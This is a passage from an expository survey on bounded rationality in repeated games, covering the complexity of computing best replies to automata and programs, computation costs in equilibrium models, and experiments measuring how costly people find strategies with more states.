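In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang show that a player can learn to beat any deterministic automaton in a polynomial number of rounds. A player who predicts the opponent's next coin always wins the round, so the opponent cannot reward or punish earlier moves.

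Passwords also help explain a problem Nachbar and Zame (1996) raise in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. Every automaton has a best reply that is an automaton, but perhaps no automaton can find it. Suppose an automaton with $n$ states reads a full description of a password machine before the game. While the machine defects, the automaton's next $L$ moves depend only on its present state, so it can play at most $n$ different series of $L$ moves. If $2^L$ is larger than $n$, there is some password it can never play, even after reading it. A larger automaton can handle these passwords but will fail with longer ones.

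A Turing machine can find a best reply to any automaton, because its memory can hold a table of any size. But the argument for modelling players as automata also applies to the planner who chooses the strategy. A planner with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, and cannot find best replies to automata of every size.

### Opponents described by a program

Gilboa's search is fast relative to the size of the opponent's table, but a program can be exponentially shorter than the table of the automaton it implements. Chen and colleagues study how hard it is to find a best reply to such a program.

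They use two standard classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. One example is satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which each variable in a formula must be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

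Chen and colleagues consider a game with a fixed number of rounds against a program that takes polynomial time to choose each move. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against it. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed list of moves by replaying the game and adding up the payoffs. To show that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, they construct a program that cooperates only after its opponent solves a logic puzzle.

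For example, the puzzle might have 100 variables and the game 1,000 rounds. The player defects for the first 100 rounds and reads the opponent's moves as an answer, with C for true and D for false. If the answer is correct, the player cooperates for the remaining 900 rounds, and otherwise keeps defecting. An opponent who solves the puzzle loses at most 100 in the opening and then gains 3 in each of the 900 rounds by defecting, totalling at least 2,600. If the puzzle has no solution, no opponent can get more than 0. Deciding whether a positive total is possible therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

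This is consistent with Gilboa's result. Someone with the automaton's complete table would only have to find a path to the cooperating state, but the automaton may need about $2^{100}$ states to remember the answer, while the program contains little more than the formula.

A best reply is easy to carry out once somebody has found it. It is a list of 1,000 moves, which an automaton can play with at most 1,000 states, or ten bits of working memory. The number of states doesn't measure how much work it took to find the list.

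If the player can also solve NP problems instantly, finding a best reply becomes even harder. The player could cooperate only if the opponent's moves set half of the variables so that the formula is true for every setting of the other half. Even checking an answer now means solving a hard problem. Chen and colleagues show that each further increase in the player's power makes finding a best reply one level harder.

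Limits on computing time can also create new equilibria, because some profitable deviations take too long to compute. Chen and colleagues prove that some pairs of polynomial-time strategies are in equilibrium if players can switch only to other polynomial-time strategies, but not if they can switch to any Turing machine.

Whether P equals NP remains open, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* confirmed on December 3, 2026, though most researchers expect the classes to differ. Some NP-complete problems have turned out to be easier than expected. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI found a faster algorithm for satisfiability when each condition in the formula involves at most a fixed number of variables. For $n$ variables, its running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any positive $c$, but still much faster than any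 polynomial. This makes it easier to find best replies to players who set such puzzles, but no polynomial-time method is known for finding best replies in general.

### How much space a best reply takes

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, because a computer can try every possible solution one by one, reusing the same memory. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding how well one can do against an in-place strategy, which uses only its $N$ stored bits and one cell for the moves, is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. The game in this version may last exponentially many rounds, so a list of moves can be too long to write down and check.

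They also ask how large a best reply has to be. Let $S$ be the size of a strategy by their measure, stored bits plus program. In a game of $T$ rounds, a best reply may also need about $\log_2 T$ bits to count the rounds. It would be convenient if there were some constant $c$ for which every in-place strategy had an in-place best reply no larger than

$$c\,(S + \log_2 T).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that no such constant exists unless DSPACE(n) = NSPACE(n). DSPACE(n) contains the problems that an ordinary Turing machine can solve with an amount of tape proportional to the input's length, $n$. NSPACE(n) contains the problems that can be solved with the same amount of tape by a machine whose rules may offer a choice at some steps. Such a machine accepts an input if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance.

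The proof uses a player that simulates a nondeterministic Turing machine. The opponent's moves determine the machine's choices, and the player cooperates only if the machine accepts. A best reply therefore makes choices that lead to acceptance, if any exist. If best replies never exceeded the limit above, a deterministic machine could try every strategy up to that size, reusing the same tape, and check whether any of them gets the player to cooperate. It could then solve every problem in NSPACE(n) using an amount of tape proportional to the length of the input.

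A best reply uses the extra space for the rule that chooses its move, either as a longer program or as room for calculations during a round. The rule can work from the opponent's stored bits, the reply's own last move and the round number, which together take about $N + \log_2 T$ bits. Apart from the round counter, the best reply therefore has hardly more states than the strategy it answers.

The extra memory that a best reply needs is also limited. If the opponent stores ten bits and the game lasts 1,024 rounds, the opponent can be in 2,048 situations at the start of a round. By working backwards from the last round, a player can find the best total payoff in about four million steps, but has to store a total for every situation, which takes tens of thousands of bits.

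A method that Walter Savitch published in 1970 needs far less memory. To find the best total between two situations 1,024 rounds apart, it tries every situation halfway between them and calculates each half the same way. There are ten levels of halving, and the player remembers only one midpoint and a few totals for each level, or a few hundred bits in all. But the calculation takes more than $10^{36}$ steps. In general, this method needs memory of order $(S + \log_2 T)\log_2 T$, so the memory needed for a best reply exceeds Chen and colleagues' limit by at most a factor of order $\log_2 T$.

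The question of whether DSPACE(n) equals NSPACE(n), known as the linear bounded automata question, still seems to be open in early December 2026. It is closely related to L versus NL, the same question for machines whose workspace grows only logarithmically. If L equals NL, then DSPACE(n) equals NSPACE(n). *Resolution of the Linear-Bounded Automata Question* (2021) argues that DSPACE(n) and NSPACE(n) differ, which would also mean that L and NL differ. But *Directed st-connectivity in o(log^2 n) space*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked on August 10, 2026, counts L versus NL as open. According to the entry, Savitch's method, which removes the nondeterministic choices but squares the space, is still the best known.

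Two proofs from the autumn of 2026 answer related questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's list of OpenAI's October results, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to machines with logarithmic space, but no paper on DSPACE(n) and NSPACE(n). In November, *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026) showed that machines with choices and logarithmic space never need more than one accepting series of choices. Neither result shows whether a machine can do without choices, so Chen and colleagues' theorem still depends on an unproved assumption.

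### Opponents with unlimited memory

If the game has a known last round, a Turing machine can find a best reply to any computable strategy by trying every possible list of moves. It can't do this when the game never ends. In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch constructed two computable strategies for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, one with no best reply and one with a best reply that no Turing machine can carry out.

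A simple strategy of the first kind cooperates until the opponent's first defection. If the opponent has cooperated $k$ times by then, the player repeats a cycle of $k$ cooperations and one defection forever. The opponent can then keep defecting and get an average payoff of $3k/(k+1)$. This is 2.7 for $k = 9$ and approaches 3 as $k$ grows, so delaying the first defection longer is always better, but an opponent who never defects averages only 2.

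A strategy of the second kind can set the opponent a quiz. In rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the player treats the opponent's move as the answer to a question about computer programs. The $i$-th question is whether program number $i$, when given its own number as input, stops with the output 0. The opponent cooperates for yes and defects for no. The player cooperates while running all the programs a little further in each round. If one of them stops and reveals a wrong answer, the player defects forever. (If a program never stops, the player accepts either answer.)

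An opponent who always answered correctly could defect in all the other rounds and average 3, because the questions become so rare that they do not affect the average. No computable strategy can always answer correctly. If one could, we could write a program that works out the strategy's answer to question $i$ and does the opposite, outputting 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. This program has its own number, and the strategy's answer to the question about that number must be wrong. The player eventually discovers the wrong answer, so every computable reply ends up averaging 0.

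*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses questions of this kind to determine which games have this problem. A computable strategy without a computable best reply exists exactly when the highest payoff a player can get in the stage game is greater than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two payoffs are 3 and 0. In matching pennies and rock, paper, scissors, they are equal, because a player who can compute the opponent's next move wins every round. Nachbar and Zame prove that the problem also arises in a large class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, when later payoffs count for less.

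Both of these strategies need memory that can grow without limit, to store $k$ or the answers to the quiz. If the opponent's memory is fixed, the opponent is a finite automaton, so a best loop always exists and a computer can find it, given enough time.

### Paying for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model each player as choosing a Turing machine, which receives an input and may toss coins. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input. This number can represent running time, memory, program length or some combination of them, and it can affect the player's payoff.

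If players may choose only finite automata, and complexity is the number of states regardless of the input, this model has a penalty for each state, as in Rubinstein's work. If there is no penalty up to some maximum number of states and a prohibitive one beyond it, the model becomes Neyman's, which limits the size of the automaton.

Because complexity can depend on the input, the model can also represent a player who decides a problem is not worth solving. Halpern and Pass give the example of someone who has to say whether a large odd number is prime. A correct answer earns \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and declining to answer earns \$1. About 3% of odd 100-bit numbers are prime, so always answering "composite" would lose about \$27 on average. In standard theory, the player works out the answer, however long the number is. If computing reduces the player's payoff, the player declines once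 working out the answer would reduce it by more than the extra dollar.

With such charges, a game may have no equilibrium, even if players can randomise. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock, paper, scissors, a win adds 1 to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts 1, and using a machine that randomises lowers the payoff by 1 more than using one that does not. Before this extra charge, the average payoff from randomising cannot be higher than the payoff from the best action in the mix, so a player always does better by playing that action every time. Neither player would randomise in an equilibrium, then, but if both play definite actions, at least one of them can switch to an action that wins.

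The same problem arises if only long computations reduce a player's payoff. A machine that tosses a fair coin $t$ times has $2^t$ equally likely results, which it cannot divide into three equal groups. It could toss twice, assign an action to each of three results and start again after the fourth, but then there is no limit on how long it may take. If the first 10,000 tosses don't reduce the payoff, it can stop after them and play rock if it still hasn't chosen an action. The probabilities are then so close to one third that neither player could gain more than a negligible amount by switching.

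Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players choose from a finite set of machines, randomising among them does not itself lower a player's payoff, and Turing machines can compute the game's payoffs and probabilities. Neyman's players choose their automata at random before the game, and randomising does not itself lower their payoffs either.

A payoff penalty for computing time can also protect a player who uses a random number generator. Someone who plays matching pennies with a 256-bit seed has at most $2^{256}$ states, so an opponent who knows the program needs at most 512 bits of memory to win all but finitely many rounds. But the opponent might have to lose about $10^{77}$ rounds first, or try as many seeds within a single round. Losing those rounds doesn't change the opponent's long-run average payoff, and the number of states doesn't measure the time spent searching.

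Halpern and Pass analyse a similar game, in which a tennis player decides where to serve and the receiver may try to guess. They assume that the server uses a secure pseudorandom generator, which means that no machine below a certain size and running time can predict its next output with a probability much above one half. If that probability exceeds one half by at most one in a million, guessing gains the receiver at most 0.002 points over 1,000 serves. If the computation needed for even a simple attempt reduces the receiver's payoff by more than that, the receiver will not try, and the server has no reason to use better randomness. Whether such generators exist depends on unproved assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

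### What each model is good for

The number of states is most useful for showing what players with limited memory cannot do. The model lets an automaton make any transition instantly, so these results hold however fast the player's computer is. The model is less useful for showing that players will reach an equilibrium, because its machines may follow rules that nobody could compute in time, and players may be unable to find those machines.

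Models that limit players' time suit players who must act by a deadline, such as trading programs. But the hardness results describe the worst case. Chen and colleagues designed their opponent to be hard to answer, whereas the best replies to tit for tat are easy to find. The results also describe how difficulty grows as programs and games get longer, so they do not show that any particular program is hard to play against.

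Turing machines without limits do not represent any real player. They are useful mainly for showing that some difficulties in the theory of infinite games come from unlimited memory and disappear once memory is fixed.

Halpern and Pass's model can penalise players for using whichever resource is scarce. Its weakness, as they acknowledge, is that a large enough penalty for switching can explain any behaviour, so its predictions are only as good as the evidence about players' penalties. They suggest experiments to measure these penalties. For example, if people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave differently when they can see how many rounds remain, that would suggest keeping count takes effort.

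Their players also know how complex every machine is and can work out which one is best without effort. Halpern and Pass propose extending the model so that each player starts with a few machines that they understand. One of these machines lets the player think, which takes effort but may produce new machines or better estimates of the old ones. A player who believes the available machines are good enough can stop thinking and act.

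## People as automata with few states: models and experiments

Game theorists who model people as automata usually give them between one and five states. Finite memory alone does not justify such small numbers, because a person who remembers only 100 bits about a game can be in any of $2^{100}$ states. Theorems about individual choice do not justify them either. *Decisions over Sequences* considers someone who looks at options one by one and eventually stops, whatever the options are. If there are finitely many kinds of option, there is a single limit on how many the person ever looks at, so a finite automaton can carry out the person's choice rule. With ten kinds of option and a limit of 20, choosing the best of the 20 requires about 200 states, one for each combination of the best option so far and the place in the list. But an arbitrary rule may need a separate state for each of the $10^{19}$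 possible lists of the first 19 options.

The argument for modelling people as automata with few states has to come from models in which a few states are enough to do well, and from experiments on what people find difficult.

### Guessing from noisy signals

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a person who has to guess which of two conditions holds, such as whether a business is good (G) or bad (B). The two are equally likely at the start, and the true condition never changes. Each period brings a signal that points to the truth with probability $\rho > 1/2$. With a small probability each period, the signals end and the person has to guess. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The problem goes back to Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, who analysed it as a question in statistics in *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970).

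With unlimited memory, the person would count the signals on each side and become almost certain in the long run. Wilson's person has only $N$ memory states. The best rule arranges them in a line, from state 1, where the person is most convinced of G, to state $N$, where the person is most convinced of B. Between the ends, each signal moves the person one state toward the end it supports. At either end, a contrary signal moves the person out of that state only with a small probability.

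A short calculation shows how well this works. Suppose that the truth is B, and let $r = \rho/(1-\rho)$. In the long run, the person moves between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. In the middle of the line, a step towards B is $r$ times as likely as a step back, so the person spends $r$ times as long in the state nearer to B. The small probability of leaving an end changes the ratios there, but the two changes cancel out over the whole line. The person therefore spends $r^{N-1}$ times as long at the right end as at the wrong one. Almost all of the time is spent at one end or the other, so the probability of a correct guess approaches

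$$\frac{r^{N-1}}{1+r^{N-1}},$$

which is Wilson's formula in a slightly different form.

If 60% of signals are correct, $r$ is 1.5, and a person with five states guesses correctly 83.5% of the time. A person who left the ends at every contrary signal would guess correctly 72.5% of the time, because they would often have to guess from the middle states, where their information is worse. A person who never left the ends would guess correctly 69.2% of the time, because a few misleading signals at the start could fix their guess permanently.

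| States | Bits | Correct guesses, best rule | Correct guesses, never leaving the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 84% | 69% |
| 7 | 3 | 92% | 77% |
| 15 | 4 | 99.7% | 94% |

Four bits are enough to be right almost every time, so a person would gain little from more. These figures assume a very long series of signals and a person who can randomise without using memory. A deterministic automaton that did not respond to 99 contrary signals but responded to the hundredth would need a counter with far more states than the line.

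When signals differ in strength, the best rule reacts only to the strongest signal for each side. Suppose four signals have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if the truth is G, and the same probabilities in reverse order if it is B. If the person reacts to all four, a step in the right direction is 7/3 times as likely as a step in the wrong one. If the person reacts only to the first and last, a right step is four times as likely as a wrong one. With five states, ignoring the two weaker signals raises the share of correct guesses from 96.7% to 99.6%, even though it discards half of the evidence.

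### How the same evidence can divide two people

Halpern and colleagues use a five-state example to explain how two people who follow Wilson's rule can see the same evidence and end up disagreeing. Suppose the truth is B. The first person starts in state 2, leaning towards G, and the second starts in the neutral state 3. Both see one signal for G and then three for B.

| | Start | After G | After B | After B | After B |
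|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second person | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first signal, for G, takes the first person to the G end of the line. If the probability of leaving that end at each contrary signal is 1%, this person has a 97% chance of ignoring all three signals for B. The second person never reaches that end and soon becomes as convinced of B as the five states allow. Someone who counted the signals would find three for B and one for G, regardless of their order.

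Wilson connects the model with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. In the model, the same happens to two people who start in states 2 and 4 and see one signal for G and then two for B. The first moves to state 1 and stays there, while the second moves to 3, back to 4 and on to 5. The model also predicts that people give too much weight to early signals over a short series, and to the latest signals over a long one.

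This matches the direction of some known biases, but Wilson does not estimate from data how many states people have. Polarisation can also arise without a shortage of states. Halpern and colleagues derive it for people with unlimited memory who find that each new signal takes a little effort to absorb, so they stop reading once they are sure enough. The two explanations differ in the long run, because people in Wilson's model occasionally change their minds, while people who have stopped reading never do.

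### When the right answer changes

In Halpern and colleagues' own model, the true condition can change, with a probability of 0.001 per round. In each round, an agent chooses between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky one, which pays 1 in condition G and −1 in condition B. The agent receives one of the four signals above only after taking the risky action, and never sees the payoff.

Their automaton plays safe in state 0 and takes the risk in every other state. From state 0, it moves to state 1 with a fixed probability, to test whether conditions have improved. The strongest good signal moves it up one state, the strongest bad signal moves it down one, and the other two signals have no effect. It does not tend to stay in the lowest or highest state, because it has to respond when the condition changes.

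The two-state version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that the automaton leaves state 0 with probability 0.2. In condition G, it leaves the risky state with probability 0.1, so it takes the risk in $0.2/(0.2+0.1) = 2/3$ of rounds. In condition B, it leaves with probability 0.4 and takes the risk in 1/3 of rounds. Each condition holds half the time, so the average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{6},$$

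or slightly less, because the automaton needs time to adjust after each switch. In Halpern and colleagues' simulations, the average was above 0.15 with two states and above 0.4 with five. An agent who always knew the true condition could get 0.5, and one who always took the risk or chose at random would get 0. Five states, which fit in three bits, are therefore enough for more than 80% of what is possible. Halpern and colleagues do not know the best automaton of each size, but they prove that theirs approaches the maximum as the number of states grows, provided that the condition changes rarely enough.

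They also compare the automaton with the most successful model from a contest in which researchers tried to predict how people choose between safe and risky actions. In that model, people sometimes explore, usually repeat their last action, and otherwise rely on a small sample of past observations. The automaton behaves similarly in each respect, which makes it a plausible description of how people behave in such tasks, but many machines of different sizes would share these features.

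### What people pay to avoid extra states

Rubinstein's model assumes that states are costly to maintain. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) tested this kind of assumption by paying 275 people, mostly students, to act as automata. A typical instruction was to type one letter until a certain other letter appeared on the screen, and then to switch. Each task had 20 moves, and participants earned money only if they made no mistakes. They first carried out 14 rules with two to four states.

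Oprea then measured how much participants disliked each rule. They could avoid a rule by typing the same letter over and over for \$2 instead. They stated the lowest payment for which they would rather carry out the rule, and a computer drew the actual payment at random between \$2 and \$6. If the draw was at least the stated amount, they carried out the rule and were paid the amount drawn. The stated amount affected only which task they got, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who asked for \$2.90 was willing to give up 90 cents to avoid the rule.

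On average, an extra state added about 24 cents to this price, an increase of roughly 20%. An extra transition, beyond the one that every additional state requires, added about half as much. The table gives the averages for five of the rules.

| Rule | States as described | Price to avoid it | Time taken | Attempts with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | \$0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit for tat | 2 | \$1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
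| Switch after the third "defection" | 4 | \$1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
| Four states with different instructions | 4 | \$1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Tit for tat, described with four states | 4 | \$1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

The participants saw only letters, and the computer chose the "opponent's" moves at random, so the prices measure the work of following a rule and not worry about what another player might do. People who made at most one mistake in the 14 tasks showed the same pattern, so the prices do not mainly reflect a fear of mistakes either.

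Some of the results do not fit a simple count of states. The table lists two descriptions of tit for tat, which prescribe the same moves after every history and so reduce to the same two-state automaton. Yet participants would pay 79 cents more to avoid the longer description than the shorter one. They evidently did not merge its redundant states the way Moore's algorithm does. The number of equivalence classes therefore measures the complexity of a strategy, but not necessarily the effort of a person who has learned it with redundant states.

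The rule that switches after the third defection shows the opposite. It needs four states, three of which only keep count, and it was 50 cents cheaper than the other four-state rule with the same number of transitions, almost exactly what participants would have saved with two fewer states. Oprea suggests that they kept the count in working memory instead of treating each number as a separate instruction. A pushdown automaton describes them better. It is a finite automaton with an additional store, where it can add and remove symbols at one end.

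Adding a state also raised the price less, by only about 10 cents, in rules such as grim that end in a state the player never leaves. Hubie Chen's measure, which leaves out permanent states of punishment, is closer to how people felt about these rules than Rubinstein's, which counts every state equally.

The effort of following a rule can change a great deal while its number of states stays the same. After ten repetitions of one of the two hardest rules, participants took about a third less time, and those who had made few mistakes at first would pay 48 cents less to avoid it, as if it had lost two states. About half of this reduction disappeared when Oprea changed the letters but kept the structure. Working through a rule in one's head, rather than typing each move, added 30 cents to what participants would pay to avoid it.

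People also differed widely, and slightly under 10% would pay nothing to avoid any of the rules. After allowing for each person's average price, the number of states explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation.

*Choosing Complexity* (2026) uses Oprea's rules in an experiment, with a planned 300 participants, in which people decide how complex a task to take on. In pilot sessions with another 103 people, who could not choose, mistake rates confirmed the order of difficulty. Oprea found that failures often came late in a task and that failed attempts took longer than successful ones, which is evidence against the explanation that people fail at hard rules because they stop trying.

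### Do people choose rules with fewer states?

People who dislike a rule may not be willing to give up money in a game to avoid it. Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, varied the number of states that cooperation requires in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the action that counted as cooperating depended on the current state of the game, so players had to track that state to cooperate. In that version, participants cooperated less and used a simpler, selfish strategy more often.

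Cooperation also fell when Jones made the defecting action depend on the state instead. This would be expected if people sustain cooperation by threatening to defect, because the change made that threat more complicated to carry out. Participants with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate. The experiment shows that complexity can affect play, but the effect may come from the extra attention the game demanded as well as from automaton states.

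In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) gave participants bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns about them from the results. The best rule was moderately complex, and most people used simpler rules with fewer states, which often earned less. In another version, a computer tracked and organised past events for the participants, who then switched to the best rule. They were evidently able to understand and follow that rule, but had avoided it because of the work of remembering where they were in it.

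Oprea's participants completed 84% of their attempts at the hardest four-state rule in the table without a mistake, although they were willing to pay \$1.73 to avoid it. This suggests that people prefer to use fewer states, as in Rubinstein's model, rather than having a fixed maximum of two or three, as in Neyman's.

Studies of repeated prisoner's dilemmas also find mostly automata with few states. In *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heller and Tubul (2023) used a statistical method to group similar behaviour among laboratory participants. They found five groups, each close to a different strategy: always defect, always cooperate, grim, tit for tat, and a version of tit for tat that opens with defection. Each of these strategies needs at most two states, but the groups departed from them in moderate, systematic ways.

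Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022, *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*) reanalysed 12 experiments and found strong evidence that people randomise their moves. They started from strategies that depend only on the last round. Such a strategy is an automaton with random actions and at most five states, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. They distinguished three types of player, including defectors and cautious cooperators. In both studies, a short memory describes most play, but the studies differ on whether to treat departures from a fixed rule as part of the strategy.

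People use larger machines when they benefit from doing so. Oprea cites experiments by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which the computer sometimes changed a player's move. One accidental defection can then start a long series of retaliations between two players of tit for tat. Most participants used more complex strategies than tit for tat, such as waiting for a second or third defection before responding. The same researchers found few strategies of this kind when there were no such accidents.

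People in experiments also keep the threat of defection, which players of tit for tat in Rubinstein's model would delete. One likely reason is that they do not know what kind of opponent they will face. If some opponents always defect, players of tit for tat use the defecting state, and deleting it would lower their payoff.

### What an estimated number of states means

An automaton with 20 states, one for each round, can reproduce any player's moves over 20 rounds while ignoring the opponent. A larger automaton can always fit the same moves at least as well as a smaller one, so researchers must decide how many moves to treat as mistakes before they add a state.

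In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) tried to estimate the numbers of strategies and states from the data. Their machines choose actions with some randomness. An "85% tit for tat" player, for example, makes the usual move in each state with a probability of 85% and the opposite move otherwise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they found evidence of two types of strategy. Both rewarded and punished the opponent, but too mildly to support cooperation in equilibrium. The method requires researchers to say in advance how likely they consider each number of states. Engle-Warnick and colleagues expected small numbers, so their estimates reflect this expectation as well as the data.

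A person with a weak memory might also use the same automaton as everyone else but lose track of which state they are in. *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2020) models weaker working memory this way, as more frequent errors in carrying out a strategy. A few rounds of play may not reveal whether a player has fewer states or makes more errors.

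Laboratory games are often too short to distinguish even simple strategies. Experimenters cannot run an infinite game, so they usually end the game with a fixed probability after each round. If that probability is 1/4, the game lasts four rounds on average. When both players cooperate throughout, grim, tit for tat and constant cooperation all look the same. A strategy that punishes every second defection has three states, but a player using it will show all three only if the opponent defects twice and the game continues.

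Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed uncertainty about the opponent's strategy by telling participants that they were playing a robot that used grim. The best reply is either to cooperate in every round or to defect in every round, depending on how likely the game is to continue. Either strategy needs only one state, so a shortage of states cannot explain why a participant fails to find the best reply in this game.

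Oprea uses automata to describe the rules that people follow, not to model human thought. Rubinstein likewise saw "an artificial element" in describing a player as a machine. He chose repeated games partly because people have strong intuitions about which strategies are more complex. Oprea's prices support some of those intuitions and contradict others.

The two states of the tit-for-tat automaton describe only how a person responds to one opponent while following that rule. Someone who plays tit for tat in an experiment also remembers the instructions and can change strategy when a new opponent arrives. An automaton that reproduced all of this would need far more than two states.
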